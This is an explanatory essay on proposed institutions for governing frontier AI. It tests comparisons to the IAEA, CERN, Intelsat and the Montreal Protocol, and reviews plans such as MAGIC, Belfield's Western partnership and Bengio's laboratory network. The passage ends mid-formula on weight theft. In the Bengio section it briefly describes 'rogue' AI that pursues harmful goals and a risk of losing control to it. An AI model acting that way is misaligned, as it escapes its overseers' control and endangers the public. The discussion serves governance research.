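# International and non-profit institutions for governing powerful AI, and the historical bodies they are modelled on

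## What is proposed, and which institutions it is modelled on

Since 2023, company founders, UN officials, scientists and some governments have called for new institutions to build or oversee the most capable AI systems. Some want an international agency with inspectors. Others want a laboratory funded and run jointly by several states, a developer controlled by a charity, or a short list of companies that a government trusts with the work. Nearly all of these proposals are modelled on earlier institutions. These include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; CERN, the European physics laboratory; Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly owned communications satellites; and the committees and volunteer communities behind technical standards and open-source software.

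### The technology and the few who hold it

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to operating a computer, whereas earlier systems did one. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that level.

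The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. They feed a neural network, a web of simple computing units, billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple calculation on two numbers.

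A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer may keep the file and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". An institution trying to control powerful AI can act on the chips, which are bulky, expensive and countable, or on the weights, which can be stolen.

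Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which alone keeps most countries out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea; no other place in its chart has more than one. Companies made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Staff at the research group Epoch AI pick the models by hand, so the list indicates where prominent work happens but is not a complete count.

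Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Almost every leading AI chip comes from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. China is a distant second to the United States, with 15% of the computing power in AI clusters in May 2025 against about three quarters, also by Epoch AI's estimate. One reason is that American export controls hold back the Chinese chip manufacturer Huawei, which will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The companies that own the chips are not quite the same as those that make the best models, since Epoch AI also found that the top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. An agency that tracks chips would therefore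 deal largely with cloud companies, while one that guards model weights would deal with the developers.

### The problem the proposals answer

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain why national law might not be enough. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that any international AI institution would have to govern.

A model that can help someone design a toxic chemical or find weaknesses in other people's software may be developed in one country, used in another and cause harm in a third. A government can therefore regulate its own developers well and still be exposed to models from elsewhere. Competition makes this worse, because states fear losing ground to rivals if they slow their own developers. Opponents of regulation were already using that argument in 2023. A few companies also control everyone else's access,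 choosing which languages a system handles well, what it costs and how closely outsiders may examine it.

Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The estimate rests on two studies from 2022, one of them about computer vision, so the exact figure is uncertain. If it holds, matching the performance of a model that costs $300 million to train today will cost $3 million in four years. Governing only a handful of developers would then be enough for only a limited time.

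The aims also conflict. Wider access to powerful AI makes power less concentrated and spreads the benefits, but it also lets more people cause harm. Tighter control has the opposite effects. Much of the disagreement between the proposals is over whether concentrated power or widespread misuse is the greater danger.

### The jobs an institution could do

Ho and colleagues list eight jobs for international bodies. Four concern research and its spread: doing safety research, building agreement among experts about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving others access to it. The other four concern rules: writing them, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. The paper groups these jobs into four hypothetical institutions.

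A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what the evidence supports, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Governments nominate the IPCC's experts, who assess the published research. State representatives and scientists then approve the summary line by line, and any amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. This gives governments a stake in the text without letting them rewrite the findings. The procedure also depends on a large body of research. The climate assessment that Ho and colleagues describe had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. Even so, this job has probably advanced further than the others. The *International AI Safety Report* already has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations,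 and the UN has its own scientific panel.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help governments put them into law and perhaps monitor whether they do. It is usually modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. Intrusive monitoring, such as inspections of large data centres, is modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

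A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI systems and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. It is modelled on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. The Collaborative could also offer access as a reward to states that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues have two doubts about the idea. Poor countries lack schooling, infrastructure and local businesses that could use AI, and access alone would not provide these. Attackers could also use general-purpose AI systems, a problem Gavi does not face with vaccines.

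The last proposed institution, an AI Safety Project, would bring researchers together and give them chips and access to companies' models so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It is modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Companies might refuse to share their models for fear that the weights would leak, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the organizations building AI systems.

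*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the literature and sorts the proposals into seven models. It counted 47 proposals when the review was announced, and the current version counts 49. The two classifications can be combined in one table if each row is a job rather than an organisation.

| Job | In the list of four | In the list of seven | Usual historical model |
|---|---|---|---|
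| Establish what the science supports | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | IPCC |
| Bring governments to a common view | No separate body | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 |
| Write rules and help states apply them | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, FATF |
| Monitor and enforce | The same organization, possibly | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA |
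| Warn of emergencies and respond | No separate body | Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board |
| Research or build AI jointly | AI Safety Project for research; Frontier AI Collaborative for building | International joint research | CERN, ITER |
| Spread access and benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

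Proposals for enforcement are especially common, while Maas and Villalobos found relatively few for emergency response. The proposals in the row on joint work differ the most. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, called for a "CERN for AI" in which data and knowledge would flow freely between the partners. Under the same heading, the review places Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would run the only advanced AI facility in the world and release results only after proving them safe. A comparison to CERN therefore gives readers very little information about a plan. Comparisons to the IAEA are nearly as ambiguous, because the agency both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and watches for violations, and a proposal may borrow either role.

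States also have options other than founding a new institution. They can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as the United States does with its chip export controls. They can also apply existing international law to AI or widen the remit of existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos study new institutions, but they warn that states now often prefer to extend old bodies and sign non-binding agreements, and that enthusiasts who cite organisations from decades ago tend to underestimate this shift.

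### Where the comparisons came from

Scholars had proposed international control agencies for AI, some modelled on the IAEA, before the idea reached heads of government. The idea became prominent through OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post published on 22 May by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find such projects. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow, before any agency existed.

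In the rest of the post, which readers have largely forgotten, OpenAI also suggested that major governments could set up a project for existing developers to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. It asked that companies and open-source projects be free to work below the threshold without licences or audits. The agency's practical effect would therefore depend mostly on where the threshold was set, and OpenAI gave no number.

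In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, TRT World reported. He added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create it. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea. The comparison with CERN spread through researchers who wanted public or open facilities to match those of AI companies. LAION, an open-source research network, asked the United States and its allies for a shared supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 of the best available chips, overseen by elected institutions.

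Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast a "regime complex", a set of institutions with separate and partly overlapping tasks, rather than a single agency. Supporters of a single agency in 2026 still include Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

### A multilateral body, a non-profit developer and a closed group of firms

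These arrangements differ in who is in charge, though people often treat them as versions of one idea, perhaps because each promises an alternative to ordinary commercial competition.

A multilateral body is one that several states found and govern under an agreement. The IAEA, for example, had 176 member states in 2023. Member governments can argue and vote against decisions they dislike, but governments that stay outside have no vote. A multilateral body may or may not build anything itself. The IAEA inspects and advises, while CERN runs particle accelerators.

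A non-profit developer builds AI itself and has no owners with a claim on its earnings. It needs no treaty, and no foreign government has a vote in it. One example is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which Stanford HAI credits with one notable model in 2025. A non-profit can also sit above a commercial developer and appoint its directors, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is in control. In either form, the charitable purpose determines what the money is for, but not who can dismiss the managers or whether anyone beyond the founders' circle has a say.

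In a closed group of trusted firms, an authority vets developers, and only those that pass may build or hold the most powerful systems. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 resemble such a group, but they accepted voluntary measures without formal enforcement, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Unlike a closed group, the accord gives nobody the power to stop other companies from building these systems. Maas and Villalobos summarise a serious objection to closed groups from Howard, who argues that central control over frontier AI would mainly benefit the companies already in the lead and anyone prepared to steal their models.

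MAGIC would combine these features. It would be multilateral and develop AI itself, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from developing AI above a compute threshold. It would therefore have to solve the problems that each feature raises.

### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone designing such an institution, or judging a plan for one, faces these decisions, and the early ones rule out some of the later ones.

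1. Whether the historical comparison holds: which facts made the older institution work, and whether AI shares them.
2. Who may build the most powerful systems: anyone, a few vetted developers, or a single joint project.
3. Whether states should run a joint laboratory, and whether it should do safety research only or build frontier models too.
4. How the members divide votes, money and control, for which Intelsat is the usual example.
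5. Who owns the developer if states do not: a non-profit, a company with a public purpose in its charter, or a wide body of shareholders.
6. Who writes the technical standards, and why companies and states would adopt them.
7. How much code and how many models to share openly, and who looks after them once they are public.
8. How to check that members comply.
9. How to get states to agree at all: when to ask them, what to offer, and which step to take first.

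## How to test whether a historical comparison holds

The first step in testing a historical comparison is to establish what its author is using it for, because only some uses require the old case and the new one to be alike. A proposal to copy the nuclear inspectorate depends on AI resembling nuclear technology in the respects that make inspection work. Showing only that governments once considered handing a powerful technology to an international body requires much less resemblance.

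### What authors do with the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "atoms for peace". She then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defines to include the Cold War arms race. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or dealt with extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

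Hatz sorted the 43 works into four problem areas. The first is the early life of a technology, when nobody yet knows how to control it. Ord, for instance, found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. The second is strategy between rival states. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The third is international institutions and agreements, including most of the argument over an "IAEA for AI". The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation, where authors study how nuclear regulators oversee plants, assign liability and learn from accidents. Hatz finds these authors fairly optimistic, perhaps because their proposals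 do not depend on agreement between rival states.

Hatz's main finding is that authors often use nuclear history without looking for an institution to copy. Some take concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a race to superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Others use history to widen the range of options. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, and that precedent makes it easier to discuss equally drastic ideas for AI. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires a close similarity between AI and the nuclear case. Her sample probably favours that conclusion, because she included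 only works whose authors already considered nuclear history instructive.

### Which uses the critics defeat

Critics such as Stewart, Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour think nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. As Hatz summarises their argument, nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and its development is hard to predict. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a broader criticism of inherited governance models. Rules based on risk categories, for example, work poorly for systems that change unpredictably. But the paper also acknowledges that policymakers often borrow old frameworks successfully, and that listing differences does not provide a workable alternative.

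The objection is strong against copying a historical body's design. If nuclear inspection works because uranium is physical and radioactive, then the main reason to expect the same kind of inspection to work for software is gone. Even then, each difference weakens the case only for the functions it affects. For example, AI's wide usefulness makes a ban much harder to agree on, but it doesn't prevent a panel from assessing the evidence.

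The objection barely affects the use of history to widen the options, because that use requires only that serious people once considered an idea. Their having considered it is very little evidence that it would work. Borrowed concepts also remain useful as vocabulary, but a forecast built on them needs its own evidence. For example, predicting whether states could reliably find and disable a rival's AI project requires evidence about AI, which the history of nuclear deterrence cannot provide.

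Hatz is too generous to warnings. She argues that differences are exactly what make a warning informative, which is true when the warning is that an institution relied on a condition that AI lacks. Ord's warning that secrecy will fail again because it failed before depends instead on similarity. It holds only if the causes of the earlier failure, such as effective spies and rival teams close behind, are present in AI too. The critics are entitled to ask for evidence that they are.

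### The procedure

Anyone who wants to copy a design should first name the one job it is supposed to do. Microsoft brought together experts on aviation, nuclear, climate, physics and financial institutions in 2023, and concluded in *Global Governance* (2024) that the functions AI needs matter more than which institution most resembles AI governance. Microsoft has a stake in this conclusion, since it would be subject to any such governance and a list of functions threatens a company less than an agency with powers does. The advice is still sound, because functions within one institution can depend on different conditions, as the IAEA's promotion of nuclear technology and its inspections do.

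The next step is to list the facts about the original setting that the institution needed in order to work. The designer then checks whether each one also holds for AI and dates the answers, because AI develops so quickly that, as Hatz points out, the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. For each condition that AI fails, the designer should say what would have to change and who could change it. If nobody could, the design is unsuitable for that job.

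Six questions cover most of the conditions that the literature raises.

1. Can outsiders see and count the thing under control? Inspection, quotas and trade rules all depend on this.
2. Do the parties whose consent the institution needs gain by joining? Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.
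3. Do states or firms hold the capability? Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas they would have to govern AI largely through companies.
4. Is there a shared view of the danger? Several authors contrast the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI.
5. Can the institution keep pace with the technology?
6. Can anyone undo a mistake? If so, an institution can start with weak rules and tighten them. If not, its first rules have to be good enough.

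### The Montreal Protocol in its own setting

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty agreed in September 1987, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which would otherwise block harmful ultraviolet light. Writers on AI governance cite the treaty because it led competing states to restrict a valuable technology before anyone had proved the harm, and many of them want states to do the same with AI.

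CFCs were easy to count, because a few companies made them in large plants. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put the number of major producers at fewer than half a dozen. The largest, the American company DuPont, had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. The treaty's formula, which the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, reprinted, multiplies the quantity of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results. A country's consumption is then

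consumption = production + imports − exports.

The weighting lets governments compare different chemicals. HCFC-123, a later substitute, has less than 2% of CFC-12's potential, so 50 tonnes of it count as less than one tonne of CFC-12.

Scientists could also check the overall result by measuring the atmosphere, without relying on anyone's declarations. WMO (2026), the UN's meteorological agency, found that the ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. But this ability has to be maintained, and according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO warns that the capacity to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

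The companies with the most to lose from limits on CFCs also stood to gain from them. CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont. Consumers and regulators in the United States had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, which left manufacturers with too much capacity, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes that would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while CFCs remained available. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes. Buyers had little reason to resist, since CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont also expected strict American regulation without a treaty, and it endorsed international limits in September 1986.

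European producers resisted longer. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, former chief American negotiator Benedick (2005) recalls finding an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Many other governments were indifferent. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," an Indian diplomat told him.

Trade rules gave such governments a reason to join. Under the 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Later they would list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those too. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members, and no member could subtract such exports when calculating its consumption. For example, a country that produced 100 weighted tonnes, imported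 20 and exported 50, including 30 to non-members, would have a consumption of 70 under the ordinary formula but 100 under the 1993 rule. Exports to non-members therefore used up the seller's allowance. A non-member that obeyed the limits and reported its data could be exempt from the import bans, so the rules penalised non-compliance more than non-membership.

Penalties alone were not enough, because industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In London in 1990, the richer members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs, alongside a timetable for phasing the chemicals out completely by 2000.

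Firms had the capability to develop substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments depended on them to do it. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that the negotiating governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes. Within months of the signing of the Montreal Protocol, thirteen producers were pooling their tests of new chemicals. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Firms' decisions about what they could replace, and when, shaped how quickly governments tightened the treaty.

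Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without a scientific consensus on the danger, contrary to the usual account. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, lists "clear scientific consensus on risks" among the conditions of Montreal's success. Benedick recalls that when governments signed, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers had reported in 1985, as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Firm evidence of wider depletion came in March 1988, six months after the signing. The negotiators did have a common body of data, including a study of nearly 1,100 pages by about 150 scientists of various nationalities, and the public was frightened. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" had a political effect that a declining trend could not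 have had.

The Montreal Protocol stayed up to date because its designers expected to revise it. Independent panels regularly reassessed the science, technology and economics, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. Even so, governments and firms were slow to act on warnings about the substitute chemicals. Industry expanded production of HCFCs, which still damaged ozone, and HFCs, which added to global warming. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single world facility for advanced AI, cites the move to "the safer HFC technology" as a precedent, but the treaty now controls HFCs too.

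Mistakes were reversible, but only slowly. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, some for more than a century. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect before it crossed a threshold and the seasonal ozone collapse began. Once countries cut emissions, the ozone layer started to recover on its own. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026), the head of WMO expects a full recovery within a few decades.

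### What a single success can prove

People who have studied the Montreal Protocol disagree about why it worked. Benedick calls scientists the indispensable element. Maxwell and Briscoe think political pressure, science and economic incentives were all necessary, but they give most weight to DuPont's interests. Falkner emphasises the technical choices that firms made after 1987. Sabel and Victor, whose work the International Science Council describes, credit institutions that let people try out solutions where they would use them, and complain that others have drawn the wrong lessons for years. These explanations would lead to different AI institutions: an expert panel, a bargain with the leading developers, or a programme of trials in each industry.

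A single case cannot show which explanation is right. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe raise this sample-of-one problem, along with possible bias in the historical record, and that Ord makes the related point that history offers no direct counterfactuals. For example, we cannot observe whether countries would have agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 if there had been no ozone hole, or if DuPont had been making good money from CFCs.

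Differences within a case can help a little. The parties to the Montreal Protocol delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting chemical used mainly in growing strawberries and tomatoes. Switching away from it was less attractive economically than switching away from other ozone-depleting chemicals. The same treaty covered them all, so the delay is some evidence that the economics mattered.

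Another test is to look at what happened when people tried to reuse the model. Many people saw the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for climate policy. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that it would not carry over, because the costs of preventing climate change would fall on concentrated industries while the benefits would be spread thinly. The disappointing record of climate diplomacy since then fits their warning, though Sabel and Victor would say that negotiators copied the wrong part of the treaty.

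Authors can also pick cases that suit their argument. A supporter of an AI treaty can cite the Montreal Protocol, and a sceptic can cite the Baruch Plan, while still getting the facts right. Nuclear history alone offers a choice of arms races, reactor safety, weapons treaties and physics laboratories. One protection is to decide which questions to ask before picking a case, and then to ask them about at least one failed institution as well. If the failed institution does as well on them as the successful one, the questions don't cover the reason for their different outcomes.

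### The same questions for AI in 2026

Chips are about as easy to count as CFCs were, because a few American companies own most of them, but they are harder to weight by danger. A tonne of CFC-12 has the same ozone-depleting potential whoever makes it, whereas the danger from a given amount of compute depends on the algorithms, the data and the use. The total effect of everyone's CFC emissions also shows up in the atmosphere, whether or not they report them, and AI has no equivalent. A quota like the Montreal Protocol's would need an accepted measure of how dangerous a model is. Without one, governments could limit the quantity of compute but would not know how much risk they had removed.

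The incentives look worse for AI than they were for ozone, because DuPont was leaving a stagnant business for a better one, while AI developers are competing to expand theirs. They also have no substitute that can do what a frontier model does without the risk. The MAGIC plan would leave most current AI development alone, but it gives companies nothing to sell in place of the systems above its threshold. A rule that requires strong safety measures comes closer to the ozone case, because developers that are good at safety could gain from it. Benedick's experience suggests that such a rule can require somewhat more than existing technology can do, since the ozone treaty made research on substitutes profitable. The rule might also entrench the largest companies, as Maxwell and Briscoe identify small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers from the ozone treaty.

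Trade measures could work for chips, which come from very few suppliers. They would be much harder to apply to what people make with AI. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and promised only to study whether a ban was feasible. Software written with a banned model would be at least as hard to identify at a border.

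AI resembles the ozone case more than the nuclear one in that private firms hold the leading capability. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI involves more diverse actors and more immediate competition than environmental problems do. Governments that see AI as a source of national power may protect their companies for reasons that never applied to refrigerants. A leading AI company could therefore support a treaty, as DuPont did on ozone, and still find its own government opposed.

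Disagreement about the danger of AI may be less of an obstacle than people assume, if Benedick is right that governments can act on agreed data before they agree on conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report* is a start on that shared evidence. But AI still lacks anything like the 1988 ozone measurements, which confirmed a disputed theory soon after governments had committed to act.

A more serious difficulty is that AI may change too quickly for treaty revisions to keep up. The Montreal Protocol was first revised in London, three years after it was signed. If training costs fall as fast as in the estimate that Ho and colleagues cite, matching a model that cost $300 million when a treaty was signed would cost about $9.5 million three years later, and many more developers could afford it. Governments would have to let an expert body change the thresholds between their own meetings, which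 would give that body more authority than a panel that only advises.

The Montreal Protocol's approach of starting with modest rules and strengthening them later worked well for protecting the ozone layer, but it suits only the parts of AI policy where mistakes can be corrected. Governments can tighten a reporting duty or a testing standard next year, and a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. But once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, changing the rules cannot undo that. Rules on releasing and securing the most dangerous models would therefore have to be strict from the start.

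## Deciding who may build the most powerful systems

Governments could limit who may build the most dangerous models, to keep people from publishing or stealing them. The four main proposals are a single project with a monopoly, a closed group of vetted firms, a network of public-interest laboratories, and licences open to any developer that meets a standard. All four require someone to decide which developers to trust, but they differ on who should decide and what a developer must show.

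### One project with a monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose the most restrictive arrangement, under which only the consortium could carry out training runs above a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. States that signed the treaty would order cloud companies to block all other runs above the limit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times that limit, so the treaty would have barred other developers from training models even much smaller than the best of the day. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

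MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would attempt stronger models only after succeeding, and without a proof they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis concede that there is little evidence yet for such safer designs. MAGIC would check its scientists' backgrounds, monitor their lifestyles, limit each to one part of the work, and require secrecy under threat of imprisonment. *Taking control* (2023), a fuller version of the plan, adds regular tests for security weaknesses.

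The member states would decide, by treaty, that MAGIC is the one developer to trust. They would have plenty of evidence about each scientist, but the institution itself would have no record to judge. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis give no voting rule for declaring a system safe enough to release, although this would be MAGIC's most important decision. They also accept that admitting scientists from every member state would weaken security, and suggest that many countries join the moratorium while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up developing frontier AI themselves in return for a share of the benefits from a laboratory whose work they could not see. The plan does not address whether states would agree to that.

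### Vetted firms under one government

Belfield wants the United States government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies to build frontier AI together. He rules out China because the risk of espionage would be too high. He thinks the programme that built the F-35 fighter aircraft is a closer model than CERN, although people often call such plans a "CERN for AI". The United States leads the F-35 programme, and allies belong to one of three tiers according to how much they pay. The tier affects how much technology they receive, which contracts their companies can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

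His partnership would not ban anyone else from training models, but chip companies would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively for a fixed period. Once it had trained a model on them and moved on to the next generation, other companies could buy the older chips. They could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's own. The partnership would start with a pilot, spend more with each generation of chips if the results were good, and eventually absorb the remaining private projects.

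The US government would decide who to trust. Belfield considers giving each member a vote but expects this would cause deadlock or leave the United States in a minority. The government would therefore consult allies and companies instead, and they could leave if they were unhappy. Allies have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC are essential to making the chips. Belfield doubts the allies could use it fully, since those in East Asia rely on American military protection. Members of Intelsat faced a similar imbalance.

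The evidence for this decision would come from security vetting and from risk assessments before, during and after training. American security agencies would run the vetting, which can cover a person's finances, drug use, foreign relatives and travel. Vetting would show whether an employee is likely to leak secrets, but not whether the government in charge will use the system well.

Belfield compares his proposed partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility and resisting misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, not measurements. The top ranking for legitimacy depends on whose opinion counts, since a country outside the alliance would have no more say over this project than over an American one.

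### A network of public-interest laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) argues that regulation will fail somewhere, and that people will then need defences against "rogue" AI, meaning a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. He proposes that several laboratories in different democracies build AI to provide these defences. The laboratories would be non-profits, independent of any government but mostly publicly funded. They would share their discoveries with one another and keep the sensitive ones from everyone else.

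A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. It would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio excludes commercial companies because investors would press them to expand, and he wants governments to negotiate the funding jointly so that no single government can use a laboratory for its own purposes.

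The democracies that pay would choose the laboratories, mainly by their mission and governance, which are easier to write down than to check. A non-profit has no shareholders, but its managers can still be ambitious or careless. Bengio's network would also add developers without removing any, so governments would still have to decide what commercial companies may build.

### Licences for anyone who meets the standard

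Under a licensing system, any developer that meets published requirements can get permission to build the most powerful systems. Belfield describes how existing national rules could develop into such a system. At first, companies would notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the largest runs before they began and the finished models before release. Companies that refused to comply would not get enough advanced chips to train such a model. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests a narrower version, in which independent experts would have to approve safety cases only for models that had passed an early-warning threshold.

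Here the regulator decides on evidence that includes test results, security arrangements and plans for dealing with problems. This evidence is more relevant than a company's size or nationality. But before training begins there is no model to test, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the first approval would rest largely on predictions.

The standard would also need frequent revision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A licensing test written at the start of that period would have missed most of what matters now.

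Even if the law lets anyone apply for a licence, almost nobody may be able to qualify. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Bengio warns that licensing could hand dangerous power to the few laboratories that qualify. If so, a licensing system would resemble the closed group, except that a newcomer the regulator turned down could ask why and apply again.

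### Racing

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. The first two are the familiar trade-off between misuse and concentrated power. The third could be a reason to have few developers or many, partly because developers may race, neglecting safety for fear that a rival will beat them.

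*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines the case for merging all Western work on AGI. A merger would end competition between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end the benefits of that competition, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. Regulation could limit harmful racing without a merger, so a merged project should be compared with several well-regulated developers.

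The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could increase the American lead and give the project time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond with a merger of its own, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to defend a pause.

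Belfield expects a joint Western project to reassure China, because an American president would struggle to secretly persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack. This would reassure China only if the allies could stop such an attack. His design gives them no vote, so China would have to believe that their threat to withdraw would be enough.

### Theft of weights

Suppose that each developer has a 10% chance of losing its model weights to a thief in any given year, and that the chances are independent. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one loses its weights is

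1 − 0.9ⁿ.

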